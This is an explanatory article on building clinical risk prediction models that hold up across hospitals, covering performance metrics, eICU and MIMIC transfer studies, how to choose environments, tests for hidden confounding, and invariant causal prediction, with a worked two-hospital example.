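# Using multiple data environments to learn clinical predictors that stay stable under distribution shift

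## Why clinical predictions fail in a new hospital, and how several environments can help

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's records (age, heart rate, blood tests, drugs) to estimate the risk of an outcome, such as death during the stay or the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers fit these models to past records, usually from one hospital or a handful, and other hospitals then adopt them. The models are often less accurate in the new hospitals because the data there differ from the training data, a problem usually called distribution shift.

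One group of methods for addressing this problem uses the fact that training data rarely come from a single uniform source. Records from several hospitals, wards or years form several environments, meaning groups of patients whose data arose under shared conditions, and a developer can compare them. Stable relationships between a predictor and the outcome are the same in every environment, while spurious relationships help prediction in some environments and weaken or reverse in others. Stable relationships therefore seem more likely to hold in the target hospital, where the model will run and from which no training data come. On real patients, relying on them has helped only some of the time.

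### Measuring the loss

Most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AuPRC is the area under a different curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged patients who really have the outcome) against recall (the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags). Many papers call it the better measure for rare events. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showed that this is not true in general. They wrote both measures as averages over t, the scores of the patients who have the outcome:

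AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AuPRC = 1 − P(Y = 0) · E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Here FPR(t) is the share of patients without the outcome who score above t. Dividing by P(score > t) gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking. This weighting suits a ward that can act on only a few of the highest scores, but it also favors improvements in patient groups where the outcome is common. The AuPRC also depends on the outcome rate, so a value from a hospital where 4% of patients die is not directly comparable with one from a hospital where 9% die.

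A model can rank patients well and still predict the wrong risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 40%, about 40% should have the outcome. Researchers often summarize calibration by a calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme.

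Epic Systems, a large American vendor of health record software, sells a sepsis model that shows both problems. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled outside tests of the model's first version on 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the company had reported. In one of those tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) list the model's use of antibiotics as predictors among the likely reasons. By the time a patient is on antibiotics, a clinician often already suspects infection.

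The second version ranks patients much better, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems that had each first tuned the model on their own data. But the scores still do not mean the same thing everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37.

### Mortality models across American hospitals

Much of the research in this field uses a few public databases from intensive care units (ICUs). MIMIC holds records from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and its current version, MIMIC-IV, covers 2008 to 2022. eICU contains about 200,000 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. HiRID contains about 34,000 stays at a single Swiss center between 2008 and 2016. AmsterdamUMCdb contains about 23,000 stays at the Amsterdam University Medical Center from 2003 to 2016.

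eICU is the natural place to measure what happens when a model moves, because it has so many hospitals in one format. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, started from 70,126 stays in 179 of its hospitals and compared the ten with the most stays. They drew 1,631 stays from each and fitted a logistic regression for death in hospital. Its 14 predictors came from the first 24 hours and are the inputs of SAPS II, an established severity score. They then tested every model at every other hospital and repeated the whole exercise on 100 random subsamples.

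The median AUROC at the test hospital was 0.801, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.778 and 0.832. Compared with held-out patients from the training hospital, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.018, but the quartiles ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032. Calibration worsened more noticeably, with a median slope of 0.853. Models trained at the hospital with the most stays, where mortality was unusually low, lost a median of 0.087 in AUROC and 0.312 in calibration slope on transfer, compared with 0.018 and 0.074 across all pairs of hospitals.

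Some of that spread is probably chance, because the held-out set at each training hospital had about 163 patients and, at the mortality rates in these data, perhaps six to fifteen deaths. The medians are therefore more reliable than the extremes.

When Singh and colleagues grouped the hospitals into four regions and moved models between regions, the loss in performance almost disappeared, with a median change in AUROC of −0.001 and a median calibration slope of 0.968. This suggests that mixing hospitals helps, but the regional models also had 5,000 stays each, about three times as many as the single-hospital models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from variety and how much from the larger samples. The models also still missed a larger share of deaths in some racial groups than in others, with a median difference of 4 percentage points across regions, compared with 9 across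 single hospitals.

All these hospitals belonged to one telehealth program, which probably makes them more alike than hospitals in general. Models tend to lose more performance when they move between countries. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, trained a neural network for sepsis on MIMIC-IV. Its AUROC on HiRID was 0.676, compared with 0.748 for the same kind of network trained on HiRID. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, transferred mortality models between MIMIC-IV and a university hospital in Dresden. The AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.12, depending on the model type and the direction of transfer.

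### What changes from one hospital to the next

X denotes the predictors and Y the outcome. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) reduces the many kinds of shift in the literature to changes in three distributions.

- **The predictors, P(X).** A model built on adults meets children, or a hospital switches to a different type of CT scanner. The technical name is covariate shift.
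- **The outcome rate, P(Y).** Researchers developed a model for deep vein thrombosis in secondary care, where patients have already passed through a filter and clots are more common. In primary care its sensitivity and specificity were lower. This is prior probability shift.
- **The relation between them, P(Y|X).** Two patients with identical records run different risks because they are in different hospitals. This is concept shift.

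Older definitions of distribution shift let either the patient population or the relation between patient characteristics and the outcome change, but not both. Wan and colleagues drop that condition because the two can change together, as in their example from sleep medicine. Researchers matched people from the general population to sleep clinic patients on every measured characteristic, yet prediction did not work equally well in the two groups. The data did not include everything that leads a doctor to refer a patient to a sleep clinic, so the groups still differed in unmeasured ways, and this changed the relation between the measured characteristics and the outcome.

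The remedies require different information about the new hospital. If only the outcome rate has changed and the new rate is known, the conventional fix is to adjust the model's intercept. If the relation between the predictors and the outcome has changed, developers normally have to estimate it again using outcomes from the new hospital, which they don't have before the model goes into use.

Shifts in the predictors are common in ICU data. Tranchellini and colleagues compared 48 vital signs and laboratory values across HiRID, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Between any two of these databases, 18 to 29 variables differed significantly on all four summary statistics tested. With cohorts this large, a significance test also picks up trivial differences. Only seven variables differed to a medium or large degree between the two American databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, compared with 16 and 18 when each was paired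 with the Swiss database, HiRID. The causes are often mundane. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) lists measuring equipment and software, local policies on drugs and blood tests, rules about which patients enter the database, and variables that some hospitals rarely record.

How much these differences harm predictions depends on whether the measurements' relation to the outcome also changes. In the data of Bohlen and colleagues, heart rate had the same relation to the risk of death in Dresden and Boston, with the lowest risk at about 70 to 80 beats per minute. But low values for the fraction of oxygen in the air a patient breathes were linked to higher mortality in models trained in Boston and to lower mortality in models trained in Dresden, probably because Dresden enters ordinary room air as 21% for patients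 who are not on a ventilator. Albumin, a blood protein, is more worrying because its values had similar distributions in the two places, yet its link to death ran in opposite directions. A hospital that checked only whether its patients' measurements looked like the training data would have missed this. Singh and colleagues found only a low correlation between the size of the shift between two hospitals and the accuracy lost.

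### Causes, confounders and the habits of staff

Some relations in clinical data are more stable across hospitals than others. Londschien and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. That effect is causal, and there is little reason for it to differ between hospitals. In ICU records, vasopressors are also associated with death, because clinicians give them to severely ill patients. Severity influences both the treatment and the outcome, but the records capture it only in part. The unrecorded part is a hidden confounder, meaning a factor missing from the data that influences both a predictor and the outcome. If another hospital starts the drugs earlier and in milder cases, the association with death weakens there, even though the drugs still raise blood pressure in the same way.

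Vasopressor use is still a useful predictor inside one hospital with one treatment policy. It is a good sign of how ill a patient is there, and a model that ignores it is less accurate. The same is true of many other traces of staff decisions in the record. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether staff had ordered the test was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where the study compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

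The standard way to fit a model is pooled training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). The developer puts all the patients into one data set and picks the model with the lowest average error, ignoring which environment each patient came from. The model can therefore rely on any association that lowers the average error, whether or not it would hold in a new hospital. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that shuffling the data together also discards the information that could distinguish stable associations from unstable ones, namely how each association changes between environments.

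### Two hospitals in numbers

A small example makes the problem concrete. It has the same structure as one that Arjovsky and colleagues use. X1 is a patient's infection load, on some arbitrary scale. Y is the organ damage present now, and X2 is how intensely staff order tests in response to it:

Y = X1 + noise with variance 1

X2 = Y + noise with variance s²

All the noise is independent and averages zero, and X1 has variance 1 everywhere. In hospital A the mean of X1 is 0 and s² = 0.25, so the ordering of tests follows organ damage closely. In hospital B patients arrive with more infection (the mean of X1 is 1) and the staff are less consistent (s² = 1). Fitting a linear regression in each hospital separately gives these slopes:

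| Predictors of Y | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The slope on X2 alone is the covariance of Y and X2 divided by the variance of X2, or 2/(2 + s²). With both predictors, X1 predicts Y up to noise of variance 1, and X2 adds a measurement of that noise with error variance s². The best weights are then s²/(1 + s²) on X1 and 1/(1 + s²) on X2. Both regressions that use X2 therefore depend on s², which describes the staff and not the disease. Only the regression on X1 is the same in both hospitals, even though the predictors and the outcome have both shifted, since patients in B are sicker on arrival and have more organ damage on average.

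Suppose we pool equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals. The best line through the origin for predicting Y from X2 alone is 0.8·X2. Each patient's error is 0.2·Y minus 0.8 times the noise in X2, so the mean squared error is 0.04·E[Y²] + 0.64·s². Now suppose the model is used at a new hospital where the mean of X1 is again 0 but s² = 9, because test orders there depend little on how ill a patient is.

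| Mean squared error | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8·X2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 5.84 |
| Pooled regression on both (0.38·X1 + 0.62·X2) | 0.24 | 0.53 | 3.56 |

The rule based on test ordering (X2) has a much lower error than the rule based on X1 in the training hospitals, so a developer who judged by those data alone would choose it. In the new hospital, its error is nearly six times that of the X1 rule. A model trained on the pooled data with both predictors fails less badly there, but it still fails because it gives X2 most of the weight.

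The stable rule also sacrifices accuracy. A model with both predictors, fitted and used in hospital A, would have an error of 0.2, a fifth of the error with X1 alone. In a new hospital with the same patients as A, 0.8·X2 still predicts better than X1 until s² exceeds about 1.44. Whether to give up X2 therefore depends on how different the target hospital might be, which the training data alone cannot determine.

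The example contains no hidden confounder. X2 is unstable because it is a consequence of the outcome, whereas the link between vasopressors and death is unstable because illness severity confounds it. In a comparison between hospitals, both appear as relationships that change.

They show up only if the hospitals being compared differ in the relevant respect. If hospital B had also had s² = 0.25, the regression on both predictors would have given coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 in both hospitals, and it would have seemed stable until the model was used in a hospital with different practices.

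## Choosing how to divide patients into environments

Before choosing a method, a developer has to decide what to split the patients by. Most ICU databases offer several candidates, such as hospital, unit, year, route of admission or insurer. A poor split can make a stable relationship look unstable, or hide an unstable one.

### What a useful division must satisfy

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) rests on two assumptions, with hospitals as its example. The predictors have different distributions in different environments, and the outcome depends on some subset of them in the same way everywhere. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, take a similar pair of conditions from earlier work by Lin and colleagues. They use conditional entropy, H, which measures how uncertain Y remains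 once we know something else:

H(Y | Xc) = H(Y | Xc, E)

H(Y | Xv) − H(Y | Xv, E) > 0

If we know a patient's stable predictors (Xc), learning which hospital, or environment (E), the patient is in adds nothing to predicting the outcome, but it helps if we know only the unstable predictors (Xv). In the two-hospital example, infection load (X1) is the stable predictor and test ordering (X2) the unstable one. Developers can't check these conditions directly because they are still trying to find out which predictors are stable, so the choice of environments has to rest largely on knowledge of how hospitals work.

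For clinical data, the requirements come to this:

- The environments differ noticeably in their predictors, or in the hidden confounding behind them.
- Patients with the same causes of the outcome run the same risk in every environment.
- Patients enter their environment before the outcome occurs, and the outcome has no influence on which one they enter.
- The differences between environments resemble the difference expected between them and the target hospital.
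- Each environment has enough patients, and enough of them have the outcome.

Environments should differ from one another but share the same outcome mechanism, and these two goals conflict. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) showed in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that the direct causes of an outcome keep the same relation to it across environments, as long as nothing has interfered with the outcome itself. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that the data identify, and with a single environment the set is empty. This favors environments that differ a lot, but two hospitals that differ in almost everything probably also differ in how well they keep patients alive, in which case they don't share an outcome mechanism.

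The timing requirement is easier to break than it looks. Take hospital A from the earlier example, where organ damage is Y = X1 + noise, and split its patients into those with above-average and below-average damage. The best straight lines for predicting Y are then:

| Predictor | Above-average damage | Below-average damage |
|---|---|---|
| Infection load (X1) | 0.83 + 0.53·X1 | −0.83 + 0.53·X1 |
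| Test ordering (X2) | 0.29 + 0.74·X2 | −0.29 + 0.74·X2 |

Both lines shift between the two halves, but the shift is almost three times as large for infection load, the real cause. A method that selects stable relationships would therefore reject infection load sooner than test ordering.

Researchers sometimes divide patients by a consequence of the outcome, though they would not divide them by the outcome itself. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) built a collection of prediction tasks in which training and test data differ. One task is to predict sepsis, with patients divided by length of stay, which sepsis itself increases. This split is reasonable for their purpose of measuring how much accuracy a model loses, but it would be a bad basis for finding stable predictors.

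Group size limits how finely patients can be divided. Londschien and colleagues counted 331 ward labels among the 159,812 eICU patients in their training set, an average of about 480 patients per ward. If 5% of patients die, an average ward has about 24 deaths, too few to fit a separate regression with more than a couple of predictors.

### Hospitals, regions and years

If a model will be used in a new hospital, the obvious choice is to treat each training hospital as a separate environment, because equipment, drug policies and testing habits differ between the training hospitals and will differ again in the new one.

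A weakness of using hospitals as environments is that the outcome can depend on the hospital itself. If one hospital has better surgeons or more nurses, patients with identical records survive more often there. Hospitals can also record the same disease differently. Londschien and colleagues define circulatory failure as high lactate together with low blood pressure or treatment to raise it. Two of their nine databases, both Chinese, contain very few blood pressure measurements, so the definition probably misses episodes there that it would catch elsewhere. They excluded these two databases from the training data for most of their analyses.

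Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found a more extreme case in dermatology. They compared an American teledermatology service with a similar service in Colombia and with skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that 3 of 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency between the American and Colombian cases, while 25 differed between the American cases and those from the skin cancer clinics. Biopsies had confirmed some of the cancer clinics' diagnoses, so the labels there did not mean quite the same thing.

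Merging hospitals into regions gives larger groups but smaller differences between them. Peters and colleagues treat a merged group as a mixture of its members. A relationship that holds in every hospital also holds in the mixture, so merging preserves stable relationships, but it averages out the differences between the merged hospitals, which leaves fewer causes identifiable. The eICU regions may be too similar to reveal many unstable relationships, since Singh and colleagues found almost no loss of performance when they applied models from one region to another.

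Patients can be divided by year of admission, which precedes the outcome and captures changes in software and policy. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC, for instance, replaced its ICU information system in 2008. In the training data of Londschien and colleagues, MIMIC-IV has 16 year categories, a database from Salzburg has nine, eICU has two and HiRID has none. However, treatment also improves over time, which changes the risk of patients with the same records. All the years in one hospital also share a laboratory, a building and many of the staff, so a relationship that has held there for a decade may still be specific to that hospital. Splitting by year makes most sense when the model will stay in the same hospital and needs to work for next year's patients.

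### ICU units

Large hospitals send critically ill patients to specialized units, which gives a developer several environments inside a single database. Suresh, Gong and Guttag (2018), in *Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning*, describe the five adult units in MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database:

| Unit | Patients | Deaths or end-of-life notes | Rate | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
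| Cardiac surgery recovery | 6,969 | 137 | 2.0% | 67% |
| Trauma surgical | 4,239 | 283 | 6.7% | 61% |
| Coronary care | 4,905 | 339 | 6.9% | 58% |
| Surgical | 5,178 | 397 | 7.7% | 52% |
| Medical | 11,395 | 1,118 | 9.8% | 51% |

The units can still serve as environments even though mortality varies fivefold across them. If patients recovering from heart surgery die less often only because their vital signs and blood tests are better, a single model can fit both them and the medical patients, and the split is a good one. The split fails if patients with the same measurements have different risks in different units, which could happen in at least three ways.

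Hospital units can differ in the treatments they offer. Suppose the cardiac unit has a device that supports a failing heart, and the model's predictors do not include its use. Patients with the same blood pressure and lactate then survive more often there than in other units, because being treated in that unit affects their survival.

How patients are routed can also make the hospital unit a poor environment, even though the unit precedes the outcome. A surgeon may decline to operate on a frail patient, who then goes to the medical unit. If the records do not capture frailty, surgical patients will do better than medical patients with the same recorded values. Peters and colleagues allow a developer to split one hospital's data by any variable that is not a consequence of the outcome, but they assume that no hidden factor, such as frailty, influences both that variable and the outcome.

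The definition of the outcome can also vary between environments. Suresh and colleagues counted patients as having the outcome if they died or if staff wrote a note to withhold resuscitation or give comfort care only. This was reasonable because such notes change what staff will do for the patient. But if staff in the medical unit write these notes more readily than staff in the cardiac unit, the unit directly affects which patients are counted as having the outcome.

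Schrouff and colleagues tested what the care unit affects in MIMIC-III. They put the medical, surgical and trauma units in a generalist group (17,641 patients) and the two cardiac units in a second group (10,442 patients). The task was to predict from the first 24 hours of data whether a patient would stay in the ICU more than three further days.

They began by drawing a causal graph. In it, age and sex influence earlier illnesses, all of these influence treatments, and all of them together influence both the laboratory values and vital signs and the length of stay. For each variable, they then tested whether its distribution was the same in the two groups of units once they had accounted for the variables that influence it. A raw comparison would mislead, because cardiac patients are older and a difference in treatment might reflect only that. They therefore trained a classifier to guess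 a patient's group S from the influencing variables V, and gave each patient in group s a weight proportional to

w = 1 / P(S = s | V)

A generalist patient who looks like a typical cardiac patient gets a large weight. After weighting, the two groups should have similar values of V, and a t-test can compare their means for the variable of interest. The procedure was repeated on bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data), and the results were combined.

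| Variable tested | Accounting for | Difference between unit groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Nothing | Cardiac patients older; 65% male against 50% |
| Earlier illnesses | Age, sex | 5 of 30 differ |
| Treatments | Age, sex, earlier illnesses | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| Laboratory values and vital signs | Age, sex, earlier illnesses, treatments | Not detected (p = 0.45) |
| Long stay | Age, sex, earlier illnesses, treatments | Not detected (p = 0.18) |

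The unit appears to change who the patients are and how staff treat them but not the outcome, which is nearly what a developer would want. However, the p-value of 0.18 for length of stay is weak evidence that the outcome is unaffected, because the test relied on weights that could become very large. When the classifier used only age and sex, it identified the group correctly 58.6% of the time, which is close to chance, so the weights were moderate. Adding earlier illnesses and thousands of treatment variables raised its accuracy to 87.2%, which means the two groups hardly overlap. A generalist patient with a 5% estimated chance of being in that group gets a weight of 20, while one with a 95% chance gets about 1.05, so a single unusual patient counts as much as 19 ordinary ones. Schrouff and colleagues capped the weights at 10 to limit this, but they still warn that the test was probably under-powered.

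The test also did not account for the laboratory values and vital signs that the prediction model used, so it does not show whether the outcome has the same relation to the model's full set of predictors in both groups. Schrouff and colleagues point to the reason for admission, which their model did not have, as a main driver of every variable in the graph. Units look more defensible as environments when the reason for admission is among the predictors, because much of the routing of patients to units then depends on recorded information.

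### Admission source, insurance and diagnosis codes

Outside the ICU, researchers can divide one widely used data set by how patients came to the hospital. In *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates*, Strack, DeShazo and colleagues (2014) extracted 101,766 hospital stays of people with diabetes from 130 American hospitals and care networks between 1999 and 2008. The outcome is readmission within 30 days. The main admission sources are the emergency room, referral by a physician or clinic, and transfer from another hospital or a nursing facility. Gardner and colleagues use this division in TableShift, where a well-tuned standard model was about 6 percentage points less accurate on patients from admission sources absent from its training data.

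Emergency patients arrive unplanned, often with little workup. Referred patients have usually seen a doctor who decided that the admission could be scheduled, and transferred patients have already been treated elsewhere. The predictors and the factors behind them therefore differ by admission source, which is determined before the outcome.

Transferred patients are a difficult group because the database contains only care within the participating networks. The number of visits in the previous year, one of the predictors, is therefore probably too low for patients who came from outside. This variation is useful because it shows that the visit count is unreliable, but the same gap also affects the outcome. A transferred patient who falls ill again may return to the original hospital, and the data would then show no readmission. Deaths cause a similar problem, since a patient who died in hospital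 cannot be readmitted. Strack and colleagues removed stays that ended in death or discharge to a hospice and kept one stay per patient, which left 69,984 stays. A developer who splits the full data set by admission source should at least remove the same deaths and hospice discharges, and could reasonably compare only emergency and referred patients.

Insurance type is a weaker candidate, partly because it is often missing. Strack and colleagues dropped it because 40% of the values were missing, and only two of the six main databases used by Londschien and colleagues, both from Boston, record it. In the United States, it also separates patients largely by age, because Medicare mainly covers people over 65, and age is already a predictor in most models. Splitting by insurance is relevant if the target hospital serves a population with different coverage, but it is of little use for studying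 the effects of different equipment or testing habits.

Diagnosis codes describe disease directly, but staff usually assign them at the end of the stay, so a complication that develops as a patient is dying ends up in the code. Londschien and colleagues still saw gains for some target databases when they used the codes as an anchor variable, which suggests that a variable that breaks the timing rule can sometimes help in practice. A safer way to divide patients by disease is to use the type of admission, or illnesses recorded before it.

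### Testing for hidden confounding across environments

Developers generally cannot tell from a single data set whether a hidden confounder affects a predictor such as vasopressor use. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, they can do so with data from several environments.

Let T be a treatment, Y the outcome and X the recorded confounders. Take two patients, i and j, from the same hospital. Their test checks whether patient j's treatment carries any information about patient i's outcome once we know patient i's treatment and both patients' recorded confounders. If there is no hidden confounding, it carries none:

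T_j ⊥ Y_i | T_i, X_i, X_j

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". This independence fails if unrecorded severity influences who gets vasopressors, as in the earlier example. If patient j received the drugs despite unremarkable records, the hospital probably gives them freely, so knowing that patient i received them tells us less about how ill patient i was. Patient j's treatment therefore helps to predict patient i's outcome.

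The procedure takes one pair of patients from each hospital and runs a standard conditional independence test on these pairs, so each test has only as many observations as there are hospitals. It then repeats the test with new pairs and combines the p-values. In Karlsson and Krijthe's simulations, the chance of detecting a confounder rose with its strength and with the number of environments. They also used records of American twin births, with states as environments and artificial treatments and outcomes. There, they detected a single hidden confounder less often when adjusting for four recorded confounders than when adjusting for two.

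When hospitals are the environments, the most doubtful assumption is that how ill the patients are, how readily doctors treat and how treatment affects survival vary independently from one hospital to the next. Teaching hospitals may well have sicker patients and also treat more aggressively, and the test can then reject even without hidden confounding. A rejection therefore means either a hidden confounder or linked differences between hospitals. Failing to reject is reassuring only with many environments. The 208 hospitals in eICU might be enough, but the five units in MIMIC-III would not be.

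A simpler check is whether the outcome still depends on the hospital once we know the treatment, but it works only if the hospital has no direct effect on the outcome. When Karlsson and Krijthe let the outcome mechanism vary slightly between environments, with no confounder present, the simpler check raised false alarms increasingly often, while the false alarm rate of their own check stayed near the intended 5%.

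### Selective measurement of lactate

Developers sometimes divide patients unintentionally. Many studies keep only patients with a complete set of predictors, and whether a patient has a test result depends on what a clinician suspected. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (Delord, 2026) measured the effect for blood lactate, which doctors check when they suspect that the circulation is failing.

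The data were 11,362 ICU stays of at least 48 hours from an older version of MIMIC. Staff had measured lactate on the first day in 50.6% of them. Hospital mortality was 18.4% in that group and 10.3% in the rest. Delord fitted a logistic regression for death to the measured group, using only routine predictors such as age, heart rate, level of consciousness and creatinine. When applied to the patients without a lactate result, the model predicted a mortality of 12.3%.

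Differences in the routine predictors therefore accounted for most of the gap between 18.4% and 10.3%, about 6 percentage points. The remaining 1.95 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17) came from a change in the relation between those predictors and death. Patients with the same age, heart rate and creatinine had different risks of death depending on whether someone had ordered lactate.

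Delord's analysis also explains when this happens. If doctors decide on the test using only information already in the model, the group with results has a different mix of patients but the same risk for a given set of predictors. In simulations, even strong selection of this kind did not change the relation between predictors and risk. If doctors also react to signs outside the model, the relation changes, and in the simulations selection through such signs alone produced an error of about 5 percentage points. The ICU data pointed to the second situation, because mechanical ventilation and arterial blood sampling, which were not in the model, strongly predicted whether staff had measured lactate even after adjustment for the routine predictors.

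Filling in the missing lactate values did not help. Delord estimated them from the patients who had results and used a model that included lactate, but predicted mortality was still 2.00 points too high.

The rules for including patients should be the same at every hospital and should not depend on which tests staff ordered. Suppose one hospital measures lactate in nearly everyone and another only in patients the staff are worried about. If the developer excludes patients without a lactate result, only the second hospital contributes a selected group. The relation between creatinine and death may then differ between the hospitals even if the disease behaves identically in both.

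### When the records contain no environments

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) assumes that developers have no environment labels, because clinical data sets often lack reliable or relevant ones. When labels are missing, several methods try to infer the environments from the data. One, by Creager and colleagues, starts with an ordinary model and looks for the division of the data in which that model appears least stable. Huang and colleagues point out that this works well only if the initial model relies heavily on spurious relationships, and the developer cannot know in advance whether it does. Their method trains a neural network with several outputs, assigns each example to the output that predicts it best, and treats the resulting groups as environments. They tested it on income records, colored digits, photographs of birds and pairs of sentences,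 but not on medical data.

These methods use the outcome to form the groups, which is risky, as the table for hospital A shows. They can put patients who did worse than expected in one group and those who did better in the other, and then even a causal relationship differs between the groups. Huang and colleagues add penalties that discourage grouping by outcome alone and protect relationships that already look stable. Whether these penalties would be enough for noisy clinical outcomes is unknown.

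Grouping patients without using the outcome avoids this problem but creates another. Suresh and colleagues clustered patients by their vital signs and laboratory values from the first day or two so that each cluster could have its own part of a prediction model. The clusters make sense for that purpose, but they would add little as environments for a model that uses the same measurements. Those measurements determine the cluster, so once they are all known, the cluster does not change the risk. A model that uses all of them would therefore look stable however much it relied on local habits.

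### A worked choice for one ICU task

Suppose a developer wants to use eICU data from the first 24 hours of an ICU stay to predict death in hospital, and the model is meant for an American hospital outside the database. Like more than half of American hospitals with intensive care, this hospital has one ICU for all critically ill adults.

Of the candidates, the hospital is the best fit for defining environments, since the model will be moved to a new hospital. eICU covers only two years, which is too short a period to divide patients by date. The version that Londschien and colleagues used has no insurance variable, and diagnosis codes are recorded too late. The regions are probably too similar. Unit types differ enough, but the target hospital has only one unit, and the comparison could be distorted if staff assign patients to units based on a prognosis they don't record. The developer can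 use the type of admission (medical, surgical or other) as a predictor rather than to define environments, since staff know it on arrival.

Many hospitals are also too small to be separate environments. The 179 hospitals that Singh and colleagues used had about 390 stays each on average. At a mortality of 4% to 9%, that is 16 to 35 deaths, too few for a separate regression on 14 predictors. The ten largest hospitals had at least 1,631 stays each, or roughly 65 to 150 deaths, which is enough for each to be its own environment. The developer needs to merge the smaller ones. Merging them at random would average out the differences the developer needs, so it is better to group hospitals with similar testing practices, for instance by the share of patients who have a lactate result on the first day. This share is a property of the hospital, and one patient's outcome barely affects it.

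The developer should then include every adult who is still in the ICU at 24 hours, with or without a lactate result, and build the first model from measurements that nearly all patients have. A separate model can add lactate later for comparison.

Two checks are worth running before training. The weighting test of Schrouff and colleagues can compare pairs of large hospitals. The accuracy of its classifier matters as much as the p-value, because a non-significant result means little if the classifier separates the two hospitals almost perfectly. The test of Karlsson and Krijthe can use all 179 hospitals, with vasopressors as the treatment. A rejection would be a reason to distrust vasopressor use as a predictor, though it would not prove that a hidden confounder exists.

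The outcome also needs checking, because a hospital that sends dying patients to a hospice records fewer deaths than one that cares for them until the end, even if the patients are equally ill. If hospice discharges vary widely between hospitals, the developer could count them as deaths everywhere or use the unusual hospitals only for testing.

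## Searching for predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere

The most direct way to find stable relationships is to try every combination of predictors and keep those whose relation to the outcome does not change across environments. Peters and colleagues introduced this method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), in 2015. It limits the risk of identifying a false cause, but on health records it often identifies no causes at all.

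### The procedure and its guarantee

ICP has four steps:

1. Pick a set of predictors. The empty set counts as one.
2. Test whether the outcome, given those predictors, has the same distribution in every environment.
3. Keep the set if the test does not reject it at a chosen level α, usually 5%. Repeat for all other sets.
4. Return the predictors that appear in every set kept.

Peters and colleagues offer a quick test for step 2. It fits one regression to the pooled patients from all environments and computes each patient's error, the actual outcome minus the predicted one. If the mean or variance of the errors differs between environments, the test rejects the set of predictors.

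Let S* be the set of direct causes and Ŝ the set that ICP returns. The guarantee is:

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 5%, the result contains only direct causes at least 95% of the time. S* is one of the sets tested, and because it is stable, the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever S* passes, the intersection contains only members of S*. Errors on the other sets cannot then add a false cause, since accepting an unstable set can only make the intersection smaller. ICP therefore needs no correction for the thousands of tests it runs. In 100 simulated settings, it selected a false cause in about 5% of runs or fewer, while each of the other methods that Peters and colleagues tried reached 40% or more in some settings.

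The guarantee requires that the outcome arises in the same way in every environment, that the regression has the right form, and that no hidden confounder affects both a direct cause and the outcome. A hidden cause of the outcome is harmless if it is unrelated to the recorded causes and equally common in every environment, because it then only adds noise.

### The two hospitals again

In the two-hospital example, infection load (X1) causes organ damage (Y), and staff order tests (X2) in response to the damage. With two predictors there are four sets to test. Given equal numbers of patients from each hospital, the pooled regressions leave these errors:

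| Set | Mean error, A and B | Error variance, A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | −0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 and 2.00 | Rejected |
| {X1} | 0 and 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | Accepted |
| {X2} | −0.11 and 0.11 | 0.25 and 0.71 | Rejected |
| {X1, X2} | 0 and 0 | 0.24 and 0.53 | Rejected |

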